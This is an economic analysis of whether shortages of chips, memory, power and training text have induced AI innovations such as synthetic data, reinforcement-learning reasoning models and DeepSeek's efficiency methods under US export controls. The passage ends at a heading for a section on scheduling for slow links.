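Electricity is a very small part of the cost of running an AI chip. A B200, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 2 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 20 cents an hour, while the chip rents for about $9 an hour. Tripling the price of electricity would add 40 cents an hour, or about 4% of the rent.

The most dramatic rise in a power price in recent years makes even less difference. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions to set what it pays power plants to be available. The price rose elevenfold, from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27, where it hit a cap. The increase works out at 1.25 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 2.5 cents an hour for the B200.

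Data centers are short of grid connections, which they mostly wait for instead of bidding for. In 2024, Dominion, the main utility in northern Virginia's cluster of data centers, warned that large new data centers could wait up to seven years to connect. New power plants also wait. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American plant completed in 2023 had taken almost five years from requesting a connection to starting operation.

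The shadow price of power can be far above the price on the bill. If a company has bought B200s but lacks the power to run them, two kilowatts per chip would let it earn about $9 an hour from each. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $4.50 per kilowatt-hour, 45 times the market price. This value doesn't appear on any electricity bill, but it does affect the companies that build data centers and, through them, chip designers. A site with a fixed 100 megawatts can run 50,000 B200s, which would earn about $4 billion a year at late-November rents. A chip that did 10% more work with the same power would be worth up to an extra $400 million a year there, while cutting the site's electricity bill by 10% would save less than $9 million.

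### Contracts, rationing and quotas

Under a long contract, what a laboratory pays for chips can differ from what they are worth. Nvidia's supply agreements extend through the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Memory makers have also kept signing long-term agreements (Han, 2026, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*). Some of these agreements keep prices within a range, so the price of some server DRAM sold in late 2026 rose more slowly than the market price (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*).

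Suppose a laboratory rents B200s at $5 an hour under an old contract while the market rent is $9. If it can sublet the chips, it should value each hour at $9. If it can't, their value depends on what else its researchers would do with them. In either case, $5 is the wrong price to use when choosing research, though a manager who looks only at the budget may use it.

Suppliers also ration. In October 2026, DRAM manufacturers were restricting shipments, so the shortage got worse while prices rose more slowly. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. This presumably means supply to buyers without long contracts, since TrendForce expects total output to grow. Those buyers can't get all they want at the current price, so the price understates the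 shortage they face.

Most researchers inside an AI company have a quota of chip time, which can be a stronger signal than a price. A researcher with 10,000 GPU-hours a month who finds a way to halve the chip time an experiment needs can run twice as many, and sees the benefit directly. But a quota in GPU-hours doesn't count memory or power separately. Saving memory helps the researcher only if the job then runs faster or fits on fewer chips. Saving power usually doesn't help, since a GPU-hour counts the same whether the chip draws 1 kilowatt or half that. Buyers of room air conditioners had a similar problem before energy labels, because they couldn't easily see how much power each unit used.

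The first premise therefore holds well for chips, though more through quotas than market prices, and partly for memory. The power shortage reaches chip designers and data center builders but hardly anyone who designs training methods.

### Cheap compute as a source of new methods

Relative prices can also change without a shortage. Epoch AI recounts that the economist William Nordhaus found the real cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, an average fall of at least 36% a year. The decline has been slower in the deep-learning era, which began around 2012. *Slowdown After 2028* uses a rate of 1.4 times more computation per dollar each year, at which a dollar buys about 29 times as much after ten years. Researchers' pay did not fall over that time, so computation became cheaper relative to their labor.

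By Hicks's logic, AI research should have economized on researchers' effort. Methods that use a lot of arithmetic to save human effort became steadily more attractive, and those methods succeeded. Before 2012, computer vision researchers spent years designing by hand the features that a program should look for. AlexNet, the network that won the main image-recognition contest that year, learned its features from examples, using two gaming GPUs for about a week. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods which exploit growing computation had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge, because computation kept getting cheaper.

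The transformer also fits this pattern. Earlier language models processed text one word at a time, which left much of a GPU idle. A transformer processes all the words of a training text at once. Its attention step compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples that part of the work. This design would have been hard to recommend if arithmetic had been expensive.

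Some of the most important drivers of AI progress came from abundance, which is consistent with Acemoglu's market-size effect. This is a problem for forecasters who expect shortages to produce new drivers. A long chip shortage would encourage methods that save compute, but it would also discourage new ideas that waste compute at first and become useful once it is cheap.

#### Did the recent shortages reverse the trend?

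Shortages did raise prices for people who rent a particular chip. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), a machine-written summary of Nvidia's November earnings call, reports that customers renewed multi-year rentals of Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) at twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since launch. A given chip does the same arithmetic as before, so each operation costs more.

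Newer chips may not have restored the decline either. A B200 is rated at about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, but it rents for 3.3 times as much ($9.07 an hour against $2.74), so each 16-bit operation costs about 45% more. With each chip at its lowest precision (4 bits on the B200 and 8 on the H100), the B200 is about a quarter cheaper per operation. The comparison is rough, because the rents come from different indexes a month apart and a B200 also has much more memory. But it suggests that renters of new chips were getting cheaper arithmetic mainly by accepting lower precision.

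Over a longer period, the reversal looks small. In 2023, during the first rush after ChatGPT, many renters paid over $4 an hour for an H100, well above the October 2026 rate. Researchers also got more expensive, and in 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them pay packages worth more than $100 million. Relative to the pay of researchers like these, compute may never have stopped getting cheaper. Relative to an ordinary researcher's pay, its price probably did rise in 2026, but from a level far below that of ten years before, and it may already be falling again. That is a reason to expect somewhat more attention to efficiency, but not to expect the field to give up methods that use a lot of compute.

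### How the industry has responded

So far, companies have responded to the shortages mostly by securing more supply. Nvidia's commitments to buy memory had reached $160 billion by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. In the short run, much of this memory would otherwise have gone to other users. IDC expects phone shipments to fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, as the average phone price rises by 28.7% in 2026 and another 16.5% in 2027. It also expects new memory capacity to go to AI and servers first. AI companies can therefore ease their own shortage by outbidding phone buyers, without any new invention.

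New plants take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes two years, partly because the equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. These estimates are for factories that make processors, but the date by which IDC expects the memory shortage to ease implies a similar wait. Epoch AI estimates two to three years for a very large power plant, near the low end of the two to six years that large American plants have taken.

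Some companies have avoided the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data center in Memphis, it brought in gas turbines on trailers to start before the grid connection was ready. It finished the site, which needs about 300 megawatts, in 122 days, far faster than usual. xAI bought an old technology rather than developing a new one. Turbine makers now have several years of orders to fill, so other companies will find it harder to do the same.

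| Response | Memory | Power | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply taken from other users or bought ready-made | Outbidding phone and PC makers | Mobile turbines | Months |
| New supply | Upgraded and new factories | New power plants | 2 to 5 years |
| Known savings | Smaller attention caches, lower precision | Capping each chip's power, pausing work at peak times | Days to months |
| New invention | New model and memory designs | More efficient chips | 1 to 4 years, with no guarantee |

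#### Savings that were already available

The attention cache is the best example of a memory saving. When a language model writes, it stores some numbers about each earlier token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The bytes needed for each token are

2 × layers × stored heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

A head is one of the parallel units that compare tokens. The 2 is there because each head stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, has 80 layers of 64 heads, with 128 numbers per head at two bytes each. If every head stored its own lists, the cache for a text of 100,000 tokens would take 262 gigabytes, more than a B200 can hold. Groups of eight heads instead share one set of lists, which cuts the cache to 33 gigabytes. Storing each number in one byte halves that.

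Lower precision also shrinks the model itself. Seventy billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. A developer can convert a finished model to lower precision in hours or days, usually with some loss of quality, but changing how attention heads share their caches generally requires a new model, or at least more training.

Both methods predate the memory prices of 2026, so on the timing test those prices did not induce them, though they may well speed up their adoption. Noam Shazeer, then at Google, proposed sharing keys and values among heads in 2019, and in 2023 other Google researchers published the version that Llama 3 uses. Nvidia's chips have supported 8-bit floating-point arithmetic since 2022, and the company announced 4-bit support in 2024.

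Scarcity can still prompt research before market prices rise, though this is a weaker claim. A GPU's fast memory has always been small and slow compared with the chip's arithmetic, and Shazeer's paper addressed that problem. This limit gave memory a shadow price for researchers years before its market price rose. But the shortage came from the hardware's design and lasted through years of cheap DRAM, so a forecaster watching DRAM prices would have missed the reason for the research.

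Power efficiency has improved for a long time as well. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 could perform about 80% more 16-bit operations per second per watt than the A100 of 2020, and the B200 of 2024 about 60% more than the H100. These peak figures show no acceleration as power became scarcer, but engineers design a chip years before it goes on sale, so any effect of the scarcity may not be visible yet. Nvidia has already announced its chips through 2028, according to Kerravala, so an idea prompted by the shortages of 2026 might not reach customers until about the time IDC expects memory to become plentiful again. Invention is therefore unlikely to get AI developers through this shortage, though it may matter more in the long run, as it did in Popp's simulation of an energy tax.

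### Why an eased shortage can return

If researchers find a way to get the same results from fewer chips, the chip shortage may not go away. In an essay prompted by the low training cost of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Epoch AI argued that such gains will probably raise total spending on compute, for two reasons. Better methods make very large training runs more rewarding, so developers want to do more of them. Better methods also make AI services cheaper, so customers buy more, especially where AI can replace something else they pay for, such as human labor.

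Whether spending rises depends on how strongly customers respond to the lower price. Write A for the work done by one chip-hour, R for its rent, and ε for the percentage by which customers increase their use of AI when its price falls by 1%. The price of a unit of work is R/A, and the number of chip-hours that customers want is proportional to

A^(ε−1) × R^(−ε)

Suppose a new method triples A. If ε is 1.5 and rents don't change, customers want 73% more chips than before. If the supply of chips is fixed, the chip-saving method instead raises rents by 44%. If ε is 0.5, customers want 42% fewer chips at the same rents, and rents fall by two thirds if supply is fixed.

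Many people call the first case the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. Epoch AI is wary of the analogy because most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency lowers total energy use, with extra demand offsetting only part of the saving. Epoch AI prefers to ask whether AI is a gross substitute for other goods. For a product that takes a small share of all spending, that amounts to asking whether ε is above 1.

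Its main evidence is that the compute needed to pretrain a model to a given level fell about threefold a year while spending on compute rose more than a thousandfold. This refutes the idea that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't establish that efficiency caused the increase, since investors' growing hopes for AI could explain much of it. More recent figures also fit both an ε above 1 and a boom that would have happened anyway. NVIDIA reported in November 2026 that its data center revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, up 110% in a year. According to DoNews, the cost of generating a token had fallen by nearly 60% since May while cloud companies were running at full capacity.

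If A triples and the number of chips stays the same, developers get three times as much work done, however high the rent on chips goes. But because the shortage returns, they can't count on one good invention to remove the constraint, and will soon be looking for another.

Demand could also run out. Spending on computers in the United States grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then shrank as a share of the economy even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that consumers already had most of the devices they could use. It expects AI to avoid this limit if AI can do most human work, since American employers spend about 60% of GDP on labor and only about 0.6% on computing hardware. If AI instead becomes only a better chatbot, more efficient methods would end the chip shortage and give investors less reason to pay for larger training runs.

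## The limited supply of text and the turn to synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Chips and memory have market prices, but AI developers took most of their training text from the web without paying for it. As they used up the best of it, they turned to training on text written by AI models and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Forecasters often cite this change as proof that a shortage can lead to a new source of progress in AI.

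### Why pretraining needs more text

Researchers usually judge pretraining by its loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a formula for the loss, the Chinchilla scaling law, which they named after one of their models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that no model can avoid, because the next word is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by too small a model and by too little text. A larger model reduces only the first of these two, so a developer who can't get more text eventually gains almost nothing from adding parameters.

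Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations. The DeepMind team found that developers get the most from a fixed amount of compute at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so a developer with four times the compute should double both the model's size and the amount of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text grows 3%. At those rates, the largest training runs need twice as much text each year, while the supply hardly changes.

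### Forecasts of when text would run out

Warnings of a data shortage came within months. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* credits a July 2022 blog post, "Chinchilla's wild implications", with the argument that data would soon hold back language models. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) then made the forecast that most later writers quote, in *Will we run out of data?* The first version predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2026, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence gives us reasons to be both 'excited and worried'*.

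Villalobos and colleagues revised their forecast in 2024. They estimated from the size of Google's index that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be anywhere from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They assumed that 10 to 40% of this was good enough to use, and that training on it repeatedly could be as useful as having up to five times as much text. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens. The largest datasets then held about 10 trillion and were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, or about a year earlier if developers trained models on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends.

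The date moved back partly because of evidence that carefully filtered web pages could match hand-picked sources such as books, and partly because of evidence about training on the same text repeatedly. Neither change required anyone to write more text. The 300 trillion figure already includes the gain from repetition, so developers can't count on repetition to extend the supply past 2028 as well.

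姚 (2026) still quoted the 2026–2032 range in October 2026, in *大模型竞争进入下半场*. Some researchers think the limit has already arrived. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) states that "Pretraining is now data-constrained." Outsiders can't check this for the leading models, because their developers don't publish dataset sizes. Other languages have less text than English. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028, according to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*.

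AI companies have also begun paying for text. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reported in July 2026 that they were buying used books in orders of up to a million, and that booksellers' sales had risen fivefold in a few months. 姚 reports that revenue at Snorkel AI, which sells training data built with the help of experts, grew 18-fold. Paying people to write ordinary prose on the scale of pretraining would cost much more. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

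The first premise does not depend on a market here, though, because the people who choose the training methods face the shortage of text directly.

### What repeated text is worth

The simplest response is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how well this works. Their largest, with 8.7 billion parameters, made four passes over 44 billion tokens and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They summarized their results in a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would do the same work:

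D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of passes after the first, and the estimate of R\* is about 15. With that value, four passes are equivalent to 3.7 times as much unique text, and sixteen passes to 10.5 times as much. The limit is 16 times as much, however many passes the developer makes.

Newer experiments are less encouraging about long repetition. In the 2023 formula, an extra pass can be useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it, and its predictions of new text get worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added a penalty to the Chinchilla law, which in its simplest form is

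P × R × N/U

where P is a constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. In one test with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the 2023 formula recommended seven passes with a model of 950 million parameters. The new law recommended three passes with a model of 2.2 billion, and that model predicted text clearly better.

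Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when the model trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. For a fixed amount of unique text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

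Repetition therefore helps least when the shortage is worst, since a shortage means that models are growing and the supply of text isn't. How developers repeat text also matters. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* describes runs in which a tenth of the training tokens were repeats. At the most harmful number of repeats, the largest model did no better than one trained on clean data with two thirds of the compute. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the exact numbers may not apply to those.

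Better training methods can help models learn more from the same amount of text. Kim and colleagues asked how well a developer could do with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. They used much stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small and so discourages memorization, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. In a separate test on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion.

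This is input-saving innovation, because it reduces the need for text by using more compute. But if the need for text doubles every year, a fivefold saving postpones the shortage by a little over two years. The figure of 5.17 is also a theoretical limit, which the method would approach as the size and number of models grew to infinity.

### Making new text out of old

Developers can also have a model write the training text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. A large model can write new material from what it learned in training, or a small one can rephrase existing web pages.

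In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to compare rephrased web text with newly generated text. To make the rephrased text, they had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, either in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. To make the new text, they gave the same model topics from the archive and asked it for textbook chapters. They then removed obvious failures with simple filters and mixed the result with ordinary web text in different proportions.

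At the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text by itself was no better than web text, and textbooks by themselves were clearly worse. The web text was unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from cleaning it up. The advantage of synthetic text also looked smaller for larger models, which are the most likely to run short of text.

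The main risk of training on synthetic text is model collapse. A model's output contains fewer of the rare facts and unusual phrasings in its training text, so each round of training on generated text may lose more of them. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of this with rephrased text but some with generated textbooks, and they tested only one round. Rephrasing is safer because a human page supplies the content. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains the rephrasing model itself, rewarding text that is faithful to its source and useful to the model being trained. But a rephrased page contains no facts that the original lacked, so this method extends the supply of human text without replacing it.

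### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Reinforcement learning comes closer to replacing human text because the model learns from its own attempts, which improve during training. The model makes many attempts at each checkable problem, a program marks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

Suppose the model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average score is 0.25. A common version of reinforcement learning weights each attempt by its score minus the average, so right answers get +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

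The method therefore turns compute into training material, but only when the problems are hard enough and the model can sometimes solve them. The model gets that ability from pretraining on human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek trained R1, its first major reasoning model, on tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers, which led to trillions of generated tokens. That is on the order of 100,000 generated tokens for each human-written one.

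The generated tokens differ from web text, however. In pretraining, every token gives the model something to predict, whereas in reinforcement learning an attempt of 10,000 tokens may produce only a single mark, right or wrong. Marking an answer wrong also can't teach the model a fact it never read. Generated attempts can substitute for human text when a model is learning to reason about mathematics and code, but much less so when it is learning about the world.

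| Response | Effect on the need for human text | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating text | Saves it | Loses value after a few passes |
| Stronger weight decay, averaging several models | Saves it | Much more compute |
| Rephrasing web pages | Saves it | Adds no new facts |
| Writing new textbooks | Partly replaces it | Lower quality, risk of collapse |
| Reinforcement learning | Replaces it for some skills | Compute and checkable problems |

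Reinforcement learning, in the last row, shifts the shortage from text to other inputs. It needs chips for every attempt a model makes at a problem, and a supply of difficult problems whose answers programs can check. Epoch AI expects such problems to become more valuable, and the growth of companies like Snorkel AI suggests that developers are already paying for specialist data.

### Did the shortage cause reasoning models?

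To judge whether a shortage induced an invention, we can ask three questions drawn from the shortages of cotton and rare earths: did the invention follow the shortage, did research grow more than in comparable fields, and would the invention have come anyway?

#### Timing

OpenAI's o1 came out in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. Both came at least two years after the first warnings of a text shortage, but before text was forecast to run out. Inventors respond to shortages they expect, so this timing fits induced innovation.

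But the main ideas behind synthetic data and reinforcement learning are older than the warnings about a shortage of text. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI had a model write many solutions to school mathematics problems and trained a second model to pick out the correct ones. In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google published STaR, a method that trains a language model on its own written reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that led to correct answers. STaR appeared within days of the Chinchilla law, before anyone had used that law to predict a shortage of text.

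A narrower shortage, of written reasoning, may have played a part. People rarely write down every step of their thinking, so this kind of text was scarce even when ordinary web text was plentiful. The STaR paper points out that large collections of human-written reasoning are expensive to make, and its method avoids the need for them. A forecaster tracking the total stock of text would have missed this shortage, much as one tracking memory prices would have missed the reason for early work on attention caches.

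The best-known public statement of the shortage came in December 2024, when OpenAI was already selling o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, told a conference that the field had reached "peak data" and called pretraining data "the fossil fuel of AI", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He expected AI agents and synthetic data to come next.

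#### Comparable research

Much recent work aims to save data. Chai and Xiong alone cite about a dozen papers from 2026 on repeating, mixing or otherwise stretching limited text. This does not by itself show that scarcity induced the work, because AI research of every kind has grown and authors tend to cite recent papers. To test for inducement, someone would have to do for AI what Hanlon did for textile patents: sort papers by the input they save, then check whether work on saving text grew faster after 2022 than, say, work on saving memory. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

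It would also be hard to sort the papers by whether a shortage of text prompted them. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies how diffusion language models perform when trained on repeated text, and argues that data is the true limiting factor in the long run. Other researchers work on the same type of model because it can generate text faster, and their papers would have appeared even if text were unlimited.

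A comparison across languages suggests that a shortage of text leads to little invention unless the developer has plenty of other resources. Muennighoff and colleagues noted in 2023 that most languages had several orders of magnitude less text than a very large model would need. OpenAI built the first reasoning models, though it had better access to both English text and compute than almost anyone. If scarcity of text were enough to produce new methods, developers working in languages with little text should have built them first. The comparison is rough because developers in smaller languages also have less money.

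#### Whether it would have come anyway

The case for inducement is that compute was growing fourfold a year and text by 3%, so the incentive to find a method that could use compute in place of text grew each year. By June 2024, three months before o1, Villalobos and colleagues had already named generated data as one of the most promising ways around the shortage, and noted that it worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where computers can check the results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, described the training as "highly data-efficient". OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling it differ substantially from those on pretraining (quoted in *what is o1; why is it a big deal?*, 2024).

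None of this shows why OpenAI began the work. A method can use data efficiently without having been designed for that, and customers would want a model that is good at mathematics and programming even if text were plentiful. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaGo (AlphaZero's predecessor) a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. Epoch AI says that many researchers had predicted that models would need to use compute better while answering, and that the method arrived once models were good enough for it to work.

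The second explanation better accounts for the invention itself. The ideas came first, but they needed a capable enough model, which more pretraining supplied. The expected shortage probably affected how much money and compute developers then put into reinforcement learning, and it may have brought reasoning models forward by some months, which would count as inducement only in a limited sense.

The text shortage hasn't ended, so we can't yet tell whether this research would decline afterward, as patents for cotton machinery did after the cotton shortage. Even if the shortage did induce the research, cheap compute may have mattered as much as scarce text. Hicks's hypothesis concerns relative prices and doesn't separate the two causes, but forecasters need to separate them. If developers found a replacement for text because they had spare compute, they are less likely to find the next replacement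 during a chip shortage.

### What the acceleration shows

Reasoning models sped up progress on several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four: Epoch's index of general capability, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked which best predicted the results of the following months.

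Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

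The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its timing. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more compute per answer and longer written reasoning within the same few months, and the study can't separate their effects. The three measures that accelerated also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. *A Bear Case*, a skeptical forecast from early 2025, predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalize far beyond such subjects and would probably not solve mathematics either. Its doubts about mathematics now look mistaken, but Epoch AI's measures provide little evidence about subjects where answers are hard to check.

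In mathematics and programming, a new driver arrived in time and was large enough, as the third and fourth premises require. The new driver more than offset the shortage of text, but this does not make the trend safe, because a mechanism that holds progress steady would have to supply roughly what the shortage takes away. Suppose capability grows by 10 points a year and the lack of text is about to remove 4. A steadying mechanism would add about 4. A new method that adds 15 raises growth to 21, and one that adds 1 leaves it at 7. In both cases, the size of the gain does not depend on the size of the loss, and a forecast that extended the old trend is wrong.

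A forecaster who only wants to rule out a slowdown may not mind an overshoot. But reinforcement learning is a single success, and the size of its gains gives no reason to expect the next method to work as well. Progress also sped up before text was due to run out, so reinforcement learning was mostly adding to the gains from pretraining, not making up for their loss. How well it can replace them will be clearer once developers can no longer enlarge their stock of human text.

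Some of the extra speed may be temporary too. A new kind of training can grow faster than total compute while it uses only a small share of that compute. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a developer's training compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fourfold, it will use all of it in about five years. After that, it can grow only as fast as the developer's supply of chips.

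## Chip export controls as a test of whether scarcity breeds efficiency

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, while American laboratories have kept buying them. These controls are the closest thing AI has to a natural experiment on shortages because, as with China's limits on rare earths, a government cut off some users of an input but not others, for reasons that had little to do with the state of research. If scarcity leads researchers to use more efficient methods, Chinese laboratories should have turned to such methods more than American ones did.

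American laboratories have been short of chips too, so they differ from Chinese laboratories only in the degree of shortage. The size of that difference depended on export rules that changed almost every year.

### What each round restricted

The Commerce Department announced the first round of controls on October 7, 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) covers the subsequent rules up to December 2024. The table adds the main changes after that date.

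| Date | Change in the rules for sales to China |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | License requirement for chips with both fast arithmetic and fast links to other chips, such as the A100 and H100, and for advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 17, 2023 | Limits that depend mainly on arithmetic, which ended sales of the H800 |
| December 2, 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory inside AI chips, and on more chipmaking tools |
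| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to fit the 2023 limits |
| January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips, in place of a presumption that officials would refuse |
| November 16, 2026 | Checks on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies |

Nvidia designed the H800 to get around the first round of export controls. It did the arithmetic used in AI as fast as an H100, but its links to other chips in the same server carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. Chinese companies could buy it legally for about a year.

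Each round of export controls made something different scarce. In 2022 it was fast links between chips, and in 2023 it was computing performance. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts the H20's computational performance at 6.7 times worse than the H100's, although the H20 had full-speed links and more memory. In December 2024 it was the memory that Chinese companies needed to build their own chips. A laboratory that started a two-year project to use less of whatever was scarcest could have finished it after new rules had made something else scarce.

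The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which relaxed the controls in January 2026, caps shipments of a chip to China at half of those to American customers and requires an American laboratory to test the chips first. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that deliveries were still negligible in July. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 25, after which Nvidia stopped shipping.

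By then Beijing was also restricting imports, to reduce China's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. Part of the shortage in late 2026 was China's own choice, so the later years are a worse test than the first ones.

### DeepSeek's methods

Most of the argument about the controls concerns DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, and R1, the reasoning model built on it. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and published an unusually detailed account of the training. Four of its methods are relevant here, and they have different histories.

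#### Mixture of experts

Much of V3 consists of layers of small networks called experts. For each token, each of these layers uses one expert that is always active and eight chosen from 256 others. So although V3 has 671 billion parameters, it uses only about 37 billion of them on each token. By the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters on every token would have needed about 18 times as many operations.

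This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips still have to hold every expert. It also adds traffic between chips, because the experts are spread across them.

The mixture-of-experts idea goes back to 1991. Researchers at Google applied it to large language models in 2017, and by 2021 they had trained one with 1.6 trillion parameters, without facing any export controls. DeepSeek improved the design, mainly by using many more and smaller experts, but the chip rules did not induce the basic method and, if anything, slow links between chips were a reason to avoid it.

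#### Compressed attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in May 2024, in V3's predecessor. This method shrinks the attention cache by storing one short list of numbers per layer for each earlier token, from which the model works out the keys and values.

For each token of text, DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes. Storing full keys and values for all 128 of V3's attention heads would take about 400 gigabytes. Llama 3 70B, a much smaller model whose heads share keys and values, needs 33 gigabytes.

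The timing fits inducement, since this method came 19 months after the first controls. But the method saves memory, and the H800 matched the H100 in both memory capacity and bandwidth. Serving more users on each chip helps a company that has too few chips, but it also helps any company that wants to lower its prices. Researchers at Google had been shrinking the same cache since 2019.

#### 8-bit training

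DeepSeek trained V3 using 8-bit numbers for most of the large multiplications, which an H800 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Eight bits cover a narrow range, so rounding errors build up over a long calculation. To limit these errors, DeepSeek divided the numbers into small blocks, scaled each block separately, and added up the partial results at higher precision. In its tests on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

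Nvidia announced chips with 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in March 2022, before the export controls. In November 2023, the American company Inflection said it had trained a model with this arithmetic on 5,000 H100s, using roughly three times as much compute as DeepSeek's V3 later did. DeepSeek contributed a careful, public recipe for training a very large mixture-of-experts model this way. A shortage may have made that work more urgent, but chip designers had already made it possible.

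#### Scheduling for slow links

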